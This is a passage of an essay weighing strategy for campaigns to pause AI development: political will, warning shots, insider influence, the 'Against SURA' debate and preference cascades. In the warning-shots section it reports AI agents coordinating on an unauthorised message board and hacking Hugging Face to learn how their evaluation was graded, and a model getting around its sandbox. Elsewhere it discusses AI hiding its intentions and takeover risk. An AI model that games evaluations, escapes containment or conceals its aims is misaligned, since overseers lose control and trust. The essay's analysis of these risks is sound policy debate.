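But a campaign for an early pause will probably fail, so its value depends heavily on how failure would affect later attempts. Suppose the campaign has a 2% chance of winning the early pause in the third row, which is 2 points better than no early pause. The expected gain is 2% × 2 = 0.04 points. If failure made the later pause just 0.2 percentage points less likely, the expected loss would be 98% × 0.2% × 20, or about 0.04 points, which would cancel the gain. If failure instead made the later pause more likely by the same amount, the campaign's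 total expected gain would double to about 0.08 points.

A few people think a pause could end our only chance to build superintelligence. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that investment drives most of the current progress and that a pause would frighten investors away. AI would then advance only as fast as chips improve, and restarting the boom would be hard. Grace finds this fear baffling. She compares it to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If wolajacy is right about investors, some supporters of a pause should find an early one more attractive, because it would last longer and be less likely to end in a sudden jump in capabilities.

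### Does an unmet demand use up political will?

If failed demands for a pause use up political will, support should fall after a prominent one. People who signed one letter should become less willing to sign another, and legislators should lose interest. The 2023 letter is a reasonable test because it was famous and the companies did not pause.

Support does not seem to have fallen. Polls found majorities for some kind of pause in both 2023 and 2026, though the pollsters asked different questions, so the results can't show how much support grew. Krakovna later signed letters in favour of red lines for AI, an AI treaty and SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed. By October 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories had signed their own letter about slowing down, according to Shapira.

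This doesn't mean the 2023 letter helped. AI improved enormously over those years, and one person who had followed the debate in Washington thought this explained nearly all of the change in what politicians would discuss. Another credited ChatGPT, which people could try for themselves. Growing alarm about AI could have hidden some damage from the letter, and support might have been a few points higher if the letter hadn't been published. The polls are evidence against a loss of support large enough to outweigh the effect of three years of AI progress, but they can't detect a change of a fraction of a percentage point, which was enough to reverse the result in the example above.

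Polls also don't measure the kind of political capital Shulman had in mind. An adviser who gets ten minutes with a senator and uses them to argue for a pause may lose the chance to ask for reporting rules. A volunteer who has never met a senator has much less to lose. Elmore made a similar point about the whole movement, saying that people were threatening to withdraw support that campaigners had never had.

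Campaigners may risk more credibility by winning a short pause in which nothing happens than by demanding a pause and not getting one. In the story of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers come running and find no wolf, whereas the 2023 demand for a pause went unmet. *We're Not Ready* applies the phrase to a situation closer to the story, in which governments impose a weak, temporary pause, people decide that its advocates had cried wolf, and development restarts extraordinarily fast.

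Campaigners can also protect their credibility by being careful about what they predict. One of the two writers whose post had started the discussion replied to Krakovna by pointing to another 2023 statement, from the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because it predicted no date, an uneventful year could not prove it wrong, and people could still quote it to a policymaker in 2025. The writer thought experts should say that international coordination would be much better than a race, and worry less about when a pause should start.

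People were still arguing about the 2023 call in October 2026, when Shapira asked Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse whether it had been a mistake. Hastings-Woodhouse had recently left the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to speak freely. In the same interview, she said several friends outside AI safety were now reaching the conclusions she had reached about three and a half years earlier. If that is typical, people who ignored the first warnings could still respond to later ones, but the friends of someone who writes about AI risk are not a random sample.

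### The warning shots of 2026

People who planned to wait for a warning shot got a fairly clear one in July 2026. On 8 July, OpenAI began a set of hacking experiments with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI let outside investigators work in its offices for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents had coordinated a hack lasting several days. Krakovna later wrote that they did it to find out how the evaluation was grading them.

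Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* observed that nothing about the attack was conceptually new. Some people call an event speculative until it happens, and the essay invited them to help work out a response now that this one had happened. Some people, including Mowshowitz, changed their position, and employees signed their letter. Hastings-Woodhouse called the hack a warning in the title of a 27 July post.

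Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned publicly about what AI would soon be able to do. His resignation and warnings seem to have reached many people who had never followed the subject. By 11 September, Hastings-Woodhouse was writing a welcome note for newcomers to AI safety, and a week later she described the field's "viral moment". On 20 September, the New York Times published an opinion piece by Ezra Klein calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

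Coxon's case weakens the argument for waiting for an event, because he created one himself by deciding to speak. Other researchers who are waiting for public concern to rise could do the same. But he may have had such a large audience only because the hack had already frightened people, and we can't know how large his audience in September would have been without it.

The events had less effect on policy and on some supporters. Many of the people who spoke up asked for a slower pace or the means to pause later, but Washington still refused to slow down, and its talks with Beijing set no limits. In November, Grace wrote that people around her still seemed to think the sophisticated position was to worry greatly about over-regulation. So a warning shot can get people to consider a proposal without getting governments to adopt it. Supporters who planned to start campaigning after a clear incident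 have now had one, and those who hoped it would make campaigning unnecessary have less reason to hope so.

### Write down what would make you start

Many people who had planned to start campaigning after a warning shot may have decided that this one didn't count. Suppose a supporter thought in 2024 that they would campaign if a company's AI agents ever attacked another company without orders. When it happened, they could say that the agents were already taking part in a hacking test, that the agents were only trying to find out how it was graded, and that nobody died. Each point is fair, but the supporter hadn't mentioned any of them in 2024, and the next incident will have mitigating details too.

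A supporter who plans to ask for a pause later, but hasn't written down what would prompt them to ask, can move the threshold when it is reached without noticing. Krakovna's "more solid evidence of misalignment" is a sensible thing to wait for, but her comment didn't say how solid the evidence had to be, so two readers who agreed with her could disagree about whether the evidence in July 2026 was enough.

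Companies have the same difficulty. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that it had stopped using one of its models internally after the model got around its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). The company restored access weeks later with new monitoring, but a critic pointed out that it had no formal standard for deciding when it was safe to do so.

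A useful note can be short. It should include:

- **The event**, described precisely enough that a friend could tell whether it had happened.
- **What wouldn't count**, so that the excuses are there before the event.
- **What you would do, and how soon**, such as speaking at a protest within two months.
- **A date** on which you will decide again if nothing has happened.

For example, a researcher might write: "If an AI system copies itself out of a company's control and runs for more than a week, I will publicly call for a US–China pause within a month, even if nobody is hurt. If this hasn't happened by June 2027, I will decide again. I am showing this note to two colleagues now." The researcher can still change their mind, but will have to explain why to the colleagues, who will remember the original promise.

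A review date matters because the event a supporter is waiting for may never come. One of Grace's readers argued that an AI system cleverer than people would have good reason to hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. Some events would also come too late. A supporter who thinks a campaign needs three years should estimate the chance that their chosen event will happen at least three years before the danger becomes unmanageable. If that chance is 40%, waiting without a review date means a 60% chance of starting too late or never starting.

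## Count what the effort would achieve elsewhere

The 0.04 points subtracted for opportunity cost in the worked sum was also an invented figure. The real figure depends on what the campaigner gives up. Money can go to almost any cause. Working time is harder to move because people are better at some jobs than others. Influence inside a company or a government usually can't be moved, since a researcher whose managers trust them can't transfer that trust to a protest group.

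### Money, and how the whole field should divide it

In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), Herd and cousin_it debated how people who want to reduce AI risk should divide their money and effort. They exchanged and revised their statements privately until both were willing to publish, and by then they had persuaded each other on many points. cousin_it's statement starts with activism to slow the AI race. According to Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a jokey AI-written summary that deserves some caution, cousin_it considers this activism undervalued and would move some money towards it, citing Ralph Nader, who made American cars safer without ever working on car technology. The summary also reports that Herd thinks broad arguments can't settle the matter because so much depends on the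 particular project, and that Herd offers simple mathematical models and a spreadsheet for readers to make their own estimates.

Both came to favour doing both kinds of work, but with different priorities. Herd most wants to know whether today's alignment results predict anything about AI systems far more capable than people, which Barlark reports is mostly guesswork at present. The answer could greatly change how effort is split between the two kinds of work. Herd writes in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that if alignment is very hard, people must shut AI development down or probably die, and if it is less hard, they should mainly work on alignment. A reply called this not fully accurate, and there are exceptions. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard may still fund alignment research if they think a shutdown is nearly impossible, and someone who thinks it is moderately hard may want a slowdown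 to give researchers time to finish.

The exchange also raised the possibility that some alignment work does harm by hiding evidence of misalignment. If researchers train away a model's visible bad behaviour without fixing the cause, there will be fewer warning shots and less public pressure to stop. One reply was that refusing to do the work now in the hope of doing it at the last minute would be like playing chicken with the headlights off. Both dangers could be real, which is one reason to compare particular projects. A project that makes a model look better behaved is much more likely to hide misalignment than one that tests whether the good behaviour is genuine.

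AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argues that people judge alignment work and efforts to slow AI by different standards. When alignment looks extremely difficult, researchers are eager to make an enormous effort, but when slowing AI looks difficult, they tend to drop the subject. A donor who makes this mistake will compare the best imaginable alignment project with an average protest.

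Comparable budgets and staff numbers for pause groups and technical safety work are hard to find, so donors should ask the groups directly. Public information suggests that the pause groups are small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026. Longterm Wiki describes how PauseAI grew from one protester to a network with chapters on several continents, but lists no enacted pause, treaty or liability law among the group's achievements. The groups' small size may mean that an extra donation would achieve a lot, but it may also mean that donors have considered the prospects and decided not to give.

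Where one donor should give depends on how the field already spends its money, as well as on how it ought to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field ought to spend 20% of its money on slowing AI and currently spends 5%. A new donor with $10,000 should give all of it to slowing AI, because the field is underfunding that work. If the field were already spending 30%, the same donor should give nothing to slowing AI, even if they agreed that 20% was the right share. The donor also needs to find a project that can use the money, and a neglected cause may not have one ready.

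### Working time

The same reasoning leads to different answers for people with different skills. Suppose an alignment researcher could produce ten units of useful research a year or four of useful campaigning, while an experienced organiser could produce one unit of research or six of campaigning. The researcher should switch to campaigning only if a unit of it is worth more than two and a half units of research, but the organiser should campaign if it is worth more than a sixth of a unit. If the value falls between those two, both can agree that the field needs more campaigning and that the researcher shouldn't do it.

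This comparison matters much more for careers than for spare evenings. In its list of projects for people who can't change jobs, 80,000 Hours suggests telling friends and colleagues candidly about your concerns, explaining them in a group chat where people find you credible, and sending reading to people who are starting to worry. An alignment researcher who spends two hours a month on this is probably giving up leisure time rather than research. 80,000 Hours also claims that the public as a whole could have a larger effect than the AI companies, but someone deciding how to spend one evening needs an estimate of what that evening alone would achieve.

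The work someone would be leaving can also become less valuable. In October, 80,000 Hours (2026) urged staff at AI companies to reassess whether their current project was still their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement or to stop it going badly, and to move immediately if it wasn't. If someone decided in 2024 that their research was too valuable to interrupt for a campaign, later events may have made that research less valuable.

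### Influence that depends on staying quiet

The Google DeepMind safety researcher who called a ban "nice in theory" gave the fullest case for protecting influence inside a company. The researcher argued that when someone at an AI company publicly calls for a ban, either nobody notices and nothing changes, or people notice, including colleagues who are annoyed about the trouble it may cause. The speaker then finds it harder to get anything done at the company. The researcher thought their own job was good for the world, both for the research and because they could make the company safer in specific ways. They didn't want to risk this for a policy they thought had almost no chance.

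They also described what would probably happen to an employee who spoke out. Staff at a large company usually need permission to speak to journalists or appear on podcasts, and the press office often has the right to edit the recording. Someone who says something inflammatory probably keeps their job but stops getting permission. Only repeated appearances on prominent shows, against instructions, might lead to dismissal. The researcher recommended persuading colleagues instead, for example by writing an internal memo or posting alarming examples of current AI behaviour where many staff would see them.

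One critic, who had written a book arguing for a worldwide ban, agreed that changing opinion inside the company was probably even better for a little-known researcher. But the critic was asking for something milder than an advocacy tour, such as a researcher mentioning in passing, on a friendly podcast about technical work, that the whole situation is crazy and everyone ought to stop. If the company withdrew permission over a remark like that, the critic would be even more sceptical of the researcher's supposed influence, since many of the field's most eminent scientists already said the same thing publicly. The researcher's presence would also help the company, because alignment research is one of the main excuses for letting the risky work continue. The critic expected that a researcher in that position could do similarly good work elsewhere, and thought leaving and publicly giving the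 reason would be much better.

The DeepMind researcher replied that any large, cautious company handles publicity this way, so the restrictions are weak evidence that it makes unsafe decisions. Talking to the media was also a small part of the researcher's effect on the world.

The researcher's dilemma is less decisive than it looks, because people have to notice a statement before it can either harm the speaker or do any good. The harm and the benefit therefore tend to come together, but the argument doesn't show which is larger. The critic's reply also has a gap, since a company may be touchy about podcasts and still listen when a researcher reports that a model has failed a safety test. Employees can check whether they have this kind of influence by listing the decisions in the past year that would have gone differently without them. If the list is empty, they are staying silent to protect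 influence they may not have, but if it includes a delayed release, they have a good deal of influence to lose.

The penalty for speaking varies between companies and over time. In 2025 the Anthropic researcher said that airing such views internally carried little penalty, and the critic pointed to another Anthropic employee who could apparently air them in public. By October 2026, however, Zvi Mowshowitz was reporting in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that current staff at AI companies, especially at Anthropic, were discouraged from discussing extinction risk, mostly by cultural pressure but sometimes by a lack of permission. Staying silent may not protect an employee's influence either. That autumn 80,000 Hours reported that OpenAI had fired three people who were working to keep its models monitorable.

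Some people with a lot of inside influence do speak out. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says the world should probably slow down now. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's main AI agency, where he was head of safety until 2026. But he also helped invent one of the standard methods for training chatbots, so an organisation would lose more by ignoring him than by ignoring a recent recruit.

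### Alexander's case for protecting the fallback plan

The largest benefit that people hope for from inside influence is a better fallback plan, meaning whatever reduces risk if no global pause happens. In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander published a post called "Against SURA", which argued that one kind of pause advocacy endangers it. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As Zvi quotes his definition, it is the belief that stopping alone and raising the alarm is the only ethical course, with no plan for what happens if the race carries on anyway. It makes three demands:

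- AI companies that take alignment seriously must stop, whether or not others will continue without them.
- Employees who take it seriously should leave those companies, even if they work on alignment and even if they think their employer is better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if others, such as China, keep going.

Alexander groups the alternatives into two plans. His Plan A covers every approach that works towards a global pause, so it is broader than the AI Futures Project's proposal of the same name. Plan C is everything else. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes the version that Alexander wants to keep possible:

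1. Companies that take alignment seriously race now, to get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI system as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

Alexander thinks Plan A is better, and he wants people to keep working for it. But he expects it to fail, so he thinks Plan C succeeds in a large share of the futures that go well. If the most worried people leave the most careful companies, those companies will have fewer people to carry out Plan C.

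Alexander and most of his critics favour advocating a global pause, but they disagree about what to ask of the people and companies who would be easiest to persuade. This is separate from the disagreement between in-principle supporters and campaigners. Elmore also wants a treaty, but she told Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. Alexander could sign the same treaty petition as Elmore and still hope that Anthropic's alignment staff stay.

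Earlier in 2026 he had complained that opponents of a pause kept hearing a demand for a unilateral pause that "almost nobody" was making. By autumn he thought SURA was increasingly popular. One reply to him was titled "Against strawmanning unilateral pauses", and his definition does invite that complaint, because someone who urges one company to stop on the grounds that the news might help bring about a treaty has a plan for the race, even if it is a poor one.

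### Zvi's answers

Zvi summarised Alexander's case in his own words and answered it point by point:

| Alexander's claim | Zvi's answer |
|---|---|
| Many actions that help Plan A hurt Plan C | True in general, but often false of the actions Alexander has in mind |
| Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and ways to verify a deal, while Plan C needs companies that take alignment seriously | All of these help both plans, though some help one more |
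| SURA hurts Plan C | True if everyone did it; a little more of it could help or hurt, and reasonable forms probably help |
| Plan A is best but will probably fail, so much of the hope lies in Plan C | True given how uncertain everything is, and Alexander's strongest point |
| People should support Plan A while preparing for Plan C | True for the world as a whole, but not obviously for each person or group |
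| SURA makes even Plan A less likely | Probably false for a little more of it |
| Effective altruists and their intellectual neighbours have reached a consensus for SURA | False, since even a weak form is a minority view |

Several of these answers rely on the difference between a whole field leaving and one more person leaving. Zvi accepts that the fallback would be in serious trouble if every alignment researcher left the careful companies, but that doesn't mean the next resignation would do harm. However, Zvi is partly answering a different question from Alexander's. Alexander defined SURA as a duty that applies to everyone, so he can fairly ask what would happen if everyone obeyed it.

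According to Alexander, SURA makes sense only for someone who holds some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is almost hopeless, at least under the conditions of Plan C; that racing to build superintelligence is wrong whatever its consequences; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help raise awareness and win a pause.

Zvi was very uncertain about the first. He accepted the second but thought circumstances might still justify doing something wrong. He rejected Alexander's comparison between building frontier AI and using it, because one person's subscription has a tiny economic effect, while an engineer works directly on the dangerous thing. He thought the third and fourth were obviously true to some extent, so people should argue about how much time racing uses up and how much a resignation achieves. Even if all four were false, he added, SURA might still be a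 good idea for some other reason.

### How likely the fallback is to work

Alexander put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, and gave a really good version of the fallback a better than 90% chance of working. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Alexander explained that a really good version would be much better than what he expects in reality, so its risk should be a little less than half of 25%. That is about 12%, which roughly agrees with the under 10% chance of failure implied by his other figure. The 90% assumes the fallback goes unusually well, so it isn't the overall chance that the fallback will succeed.

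Christiano is much more worried. He thinks that if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%. He hopes they will do better, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

Plan C depends on current methods keeping AI systems under control until those systems can do alignment research themselves. In *The Curve Bends You*, Zvi thinks this is close to the worst possible plan, because alignment is one of the hardest things for an AI system to get right and each system would pass its mistakes on to the next. In his reply to Alexander, he was less sure and said it might work, but he listed several ways it could fail. The method may not work even if it is carried out well, the companies seem unlikely to do that, and even a successful company may have a disastrous plan for what to do with an aligned superintelligence.

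Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. He also thought a country should be willing to risk war to stop a foreign laboratory from building superintelligence, which would make staying ahead much less important. Alexander answered that this applies only in the small fraction of cases where the US government takes alignment very seriously and China's doesn't.

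The lead may be at the short end of Habryka's range. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies about six or seven months behind American ones. Plan C also requires the careful companies to be ahead of everyone who won't join their pause, so a six-month lead over China is little help if an uncooperative American rival is only six weeks behind.

Whether a campaign is worthwhile can depend on how likely the fallback is to work. To use invented numbers, suppose a campaign for unilateral stops raises the chance of a global pause from 5% to 6% but makes the fallback half a percentage point less likely to work. Suppose also that things go well 85% of the time after a global pause.

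| | Fallback works 60% of the time | Fallback works 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the likelier pause | 1% × 25 = +0.25 points | 1% × 75 = +0.75 points |
| Loss from the weaker fallback | 94% × 0.5 = −0.47 points | 94% × 0.5 = −0.47 points |
| **Total** | **−0.22 points** | **+0.28 points** |

Two people could agree on everything the campaign would do and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how well things would go without a pause. If Zvi is right that reasonable forms of the campaign would strengthen the fallback, the total is positive in both columns.

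### Companies and countries that stop alone

A company probably has the most to lose by stopping alone. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. Suppose a careful company has an even chance of reaching superintelligence first, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it does and a 40% risk if a rival does. The overall risk is 27.5%. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 40%. If a global pause would cut the risk to 5%, the company's exit would have to raise the chance of a pause by about 36 percentage points to offset that increase. But if the careful company is only slightly safer than its rivals, with a 35% risk, about 7 points would be enough.

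That calculation assumes that the careful company doesn't speed up the race by taking part. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends taking part as a "race to the top", in which one company shows that responsible practices are possible and others copy them. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says this often makes those companies more interested in the practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi likes this but replies that Anthropic also leads others to race towards superintelligence, and could set the same example from second place.

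Plan C also requires careful companies to give up some of their lead at a critical time, and the evidence on whether they would is mixed. In November, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post by Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company can check the original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks over its Astra model, but Rodriguez says it later released Astra even though testers had warned it that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe.

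A country may lose less by slowing down than a company would. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 or 14 months behind American ones if they couldn't learn from American models and copy methods that work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Limits on computing power would therefore shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and longer safety testing before release might not shrink it at all. This supports Larks and Elmore against Shulman on how much Chinese progress depends on imitation. It is better evidence for a slowdown than for a complete halt, which would eliminate any lead if it lasted long enough.

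### Whether the careful company is a lesser evil

Vitalik objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He sees little practical difference between it and the openly nationalistic view that America should win the race because Americans are the good guys. He appeals to a principle from Alexander's own older essays, that people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone adopted them. A Chinese company that trusted its own intentions could also use Plan C to justify racing.

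Alexander replied that a mutual pause was his first choice and a pause among the careful companies his second. But if bargaining fails, he doesn't think the next step is to press the better side to surrender. He would prefer a world without nuclear weapons, for example, but wouldn't ask one country to disarm while its enemies stay armed. He also wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil.

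In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes that reply and offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the second militia or arrest it as well. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than the staff of the company already building one.

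The comparisons differ mainly in whether the better side's project is likely to cause the disaster. Pace's doomsday device threatens to kill everyone, while a Ukrainian victory doesn't. Nuclear weapons fall in between because they could kill enormous numbers of people, but normally only if somebody decides to use them. An AI system that escaped its makers' control could kill people without anyone deciding that it should. So the analogies are persuasive only to the extent that someone already agrees about how dangerous the careful company's AI would be.

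### Which employees should leave

Resignations can attract attention. An analyst quoted by Zvi found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week around Coxon's departure as in the previous year. Their effect on the fallback depends on who leaves. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. If his departure slowed that work at all, it helped both plans. But when an alignment researcher leaves, the company may lose someone who would have objected to a dangerous release.

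According to Barlark, the exchange between Herd and cousin_it included a compromise on whether worried staff should quit AI companies. Ideally, fewer than 5% of alignment staff would quit loudly (fewer than ten at a company with 200), along with a larger share of the people who make models more capable. If all the worried people left, only the optimists would remain. Alignment researchers can't follow this rule without knowing what their colleagues intend, so someone thinking of leaving should ask trusted colleagues first. The best person to go may be the one whose work the others could most easily take over.

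## Does declining to campaign make a pause impossible?

When people say that a pause won't happen, some campaigners reply that staying quiet helps to make the prediction come true.

### "YOU ARE the Overton window"

Connor Leahy, who headed the AI company Conjecture, and his co-writer Gabe made this reply bluntly in a 2023 post. They had discussed a moratorium with investors, politicians and people who work on AI safety. They wrote that too many of these people thought stopping would be great but infeasible, and so chose to advocate something feasible. These people also thought that saying anything too extreme would make others take their feasible proposals less seriously, so they decided to be tactical about what they said, without telling outright lies.

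Leahy and Gabe answered that people who feel stuck in the Overton window are themselves part of what defines it. The range of respectable policies depends on what respectable people say in public. If most of them want a halt but ask for something milder, a politician who listens to them will conclude that only a fringe wants a halt. Leahy and Gabe said people had often told them they were in the minority, and that most of the AI safety community thought there was an acceptable way to keep building larger models.

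They blamed this on public enthusiasm for responsible scaling policies, the conditional commitments that Karnofsky had promoted. Dario Amodei, they wrote, had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had called its own proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. So the damage they described came less from failing to campaign than from presenting a milder policy as the sensible middle, which makes a moratorium look extreme. Saying nothing about a moratorium leaves its reputation roughly where it was.

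The post also called tactical silence lying, and readers objected. One pointed out that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That is honest as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. I think this answers the accusation of lying for anyone who would admit to wanting a halt if asked. It doesn't answer the complaint about the Overton window, because an honest campaign for $15 can still leave people thinking nobody wants $20.

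Another reader asked whether most people at the organisations in question believed that AI progress should stop. The reader feared that, if they didn't, campaigners would start treating genuine disagreement as dishonesty. This question matters more than the argument about lying, because the reply depends on researchers privately supporting a halt. If they are quiet because they oppose one, a halt would look less popular than it does now if they all spoke candidly.

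### What leaders hear from the laboratories

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had written a book arguing for a worldwide ban, made a gentler version of the argument in the 2025 discussion. He said that most policymakers cannot tell whether the race to superintelligence or its danger is real, so they look to the people building the systems. Those people talk about risks but rarely say the world would be better off without the race, because they expect it to continue whatever they say. Policymakers hear no alarm and do nothing, which seems to confirm that the researchers were right to expect the race to continue.

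Soares thought there was a huge difference between saying that AI carries a lot of risk and asking the world to shut down everyone, "including me". A company can warn of the risk while asking for funding, or for help to beat a less careful rival. Several elected officials had told him they noticed that the request for a shutdown was missing. Another participant said that politicians who learn about the danger sometimes ask whether the experts support stopping, or just want more money for their work.

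A US Senate hearing in May 2023 shows how the signal can get lost, as a reader of Leahy and Gabe described. A senator could easily have left without learning whether Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was worried about extinction. Senator Richard Blumenthal brought up Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but then asked about jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, told the senators that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. When asked again, Altman said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world".

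Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind safety researcher who had called a ban "nice in theory", doubted that statements by staff would change much, since famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton were already raising the alarm and company chiefs were not. He also thought many safety researchers really disagreed with a halt, so he would be shocked if more than 50 employees ever made such a statement. Even if half of the companies' safety researchers came out in favour, he thought, officials would still see experts contradicting each other.

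Soares accepted that 50 would be hard to reach. But he thought even 12 respected people at one company could make the view acceptable among their colleagues, and that this would eventually make it easier for the company's leaders to express it. He also didn't think his case depended on winning a halt, because governments that understood the danger might respond better in other ways. For example, even without a treaty, they might sabotage each other's superintelligence projects out of fear for their own survival.

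The discussion contained some evidence for both of them. One participant supported a global ban and wrote that they had often said so in conversation but probably never in public. That is the kind of hidden support Soares had in mind. But an OpenAI employee opposed a pause and thought the chance of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny. Nobody knew how many of their silent colleagues held each view.

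### How one silence can stop a hundred people

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that explains how much could depend on a few people. Suppose 100 researchers all want a halt, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must speak up before they will. One has a threshold of 0, the next a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first speaks up unprompted, which is enough for the second to join. Those two are enough for the third, and eventually all 100 have spoken up.

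Now suppose the researcher with a threshold of 1 commits to staying silent. The first researcher still speaks, but the next most willing needs to hear two voices and hears only one, so nobody else speaks. An outsider would conclude that one outlier wants a halt and the other 99 researchers don't, although nobody's opinion has changed.

| Who stays silent | How many speak |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 |
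| The researcher with a threshold of 99 | 99 |
| The researcher with a threshold of 50 | 50 |
| The researcher with a threshold of 1 | 1 |
| The researcher with a threshold of 0 | 0 |

If you were one of the 100 and didn't know your place in the order, your silence would on average leave only about 50 people speaking.

The economist Timur Kuran explained why people would not see this coming. He called hiding what you want because of social pressure "preference falsification", and argued that it helps explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. People who hide their opinions usually hide their thresholds too, so a group can be one voice away from a cascade without anybody noticing. A researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind described a similar pressure. They had felt a vague fear of speaking publicly, but looking back could often find nothing specific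 worth fearing. At one point they hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI but were still scared of doing anything that might get them fired.

The model makes the campaigners' argument look stronger than it is, because it has exactly one researcher at each threshold. If there were two at each, 200 in all, any one of them could stay silent and the other 199 would still speak. If everyone except the first speaker had a threshold of at least 10, a second person speaking would not lead anyone else to join. Thresholds also depend on how much a person would risk by acting. The Anthropic researcher who would probably have quit if enough staff at rival companies felt the same way has a very high threshold for resigning, but a low one for stating an opinion.

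Nanda's objection also fits the model. Suppose 60 of the 100 researchers really oppose a halt and will never call for one, while the other 40 have thresholds from 0 to 39. All 40 will speak, and the cascade will stop there. It will have revealed considerable hidden support, but officials will still see a divided profession.

A cascade can also exaggerate agreement. One participant in the 2025 discussion predicted that if safety researchers were expected to take a public stance, they would often be pressured to make extreme statements. This fits Kuran's account, in which people can hide doubts about a popular cause as well as support for an unpopular one. An official who wants to know what researchers privately think should therefore give more weight to the first few signatures than to the last few hundred.

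### From agreement to a treaty

Even a complete cascade would only produce visible agreement among experts. The United States and China would then have to act on it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of experts visibly agreeing on a halt, a 10% chance that the United States acts if they do, and a 30% chance that China reciprocates. The chance of a pause by this route is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6%. If everyone who privately favours a halt says so, and the chance of visible agreement rises to 80%, the chance of a pause rises to 2.4%.

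Speaking up has made a pause four times as likely, so the campaigners are right that silence was holding it back. But a pause remains very unlikely, so the people who predicted failure are right too. Robert Merton, the sociologist who introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", meant a belief that starts out false and becomes true because people act on it. On these figures, "there probably won't be a pause" is true whether or not anybody acts on it. It would be a self-fulfilling prophecy only if governments were much more responsive:

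| Chance of a pause by this route | Visible agreement 20% likely | Visible agreement 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| US acts 10% of the time, China then joins 30% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| US acts 80% of the time, China then joins 80% | 12.8% | 51.2% |

In the second row, researchers' silence could make a likely pause unlikely. So people who argue about whether that silence would prevent a pause may mostly be disagreeing about the US and Chinese governments.

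A small rise in the chance of a pause can still be worth a lot. In the first worked example, a good pause was worth 30 points, so a rise of 1.8 percentage points would be worth 0.54 points, more than three times what the whole campaign gained from a good pause. But this is the combined effect of everyone who speaks, and one researcher is responsible for much of it only if their silence would have stopped the others from speaking.

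### May I treat my own refusal as a fact?

It is odd for a researcher to say that a halt is infeasible because researchers won't ask for one. Philosophers have argued about a similar oddity since 1986, when Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate. An editor invites the professor to review a book. The professor is the best person to do it and has plenty of time. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is worse than letting the editor ask somebody else. Only his own procrastination would prevent him from writing it. Philosophers disagree about whether he should accept.

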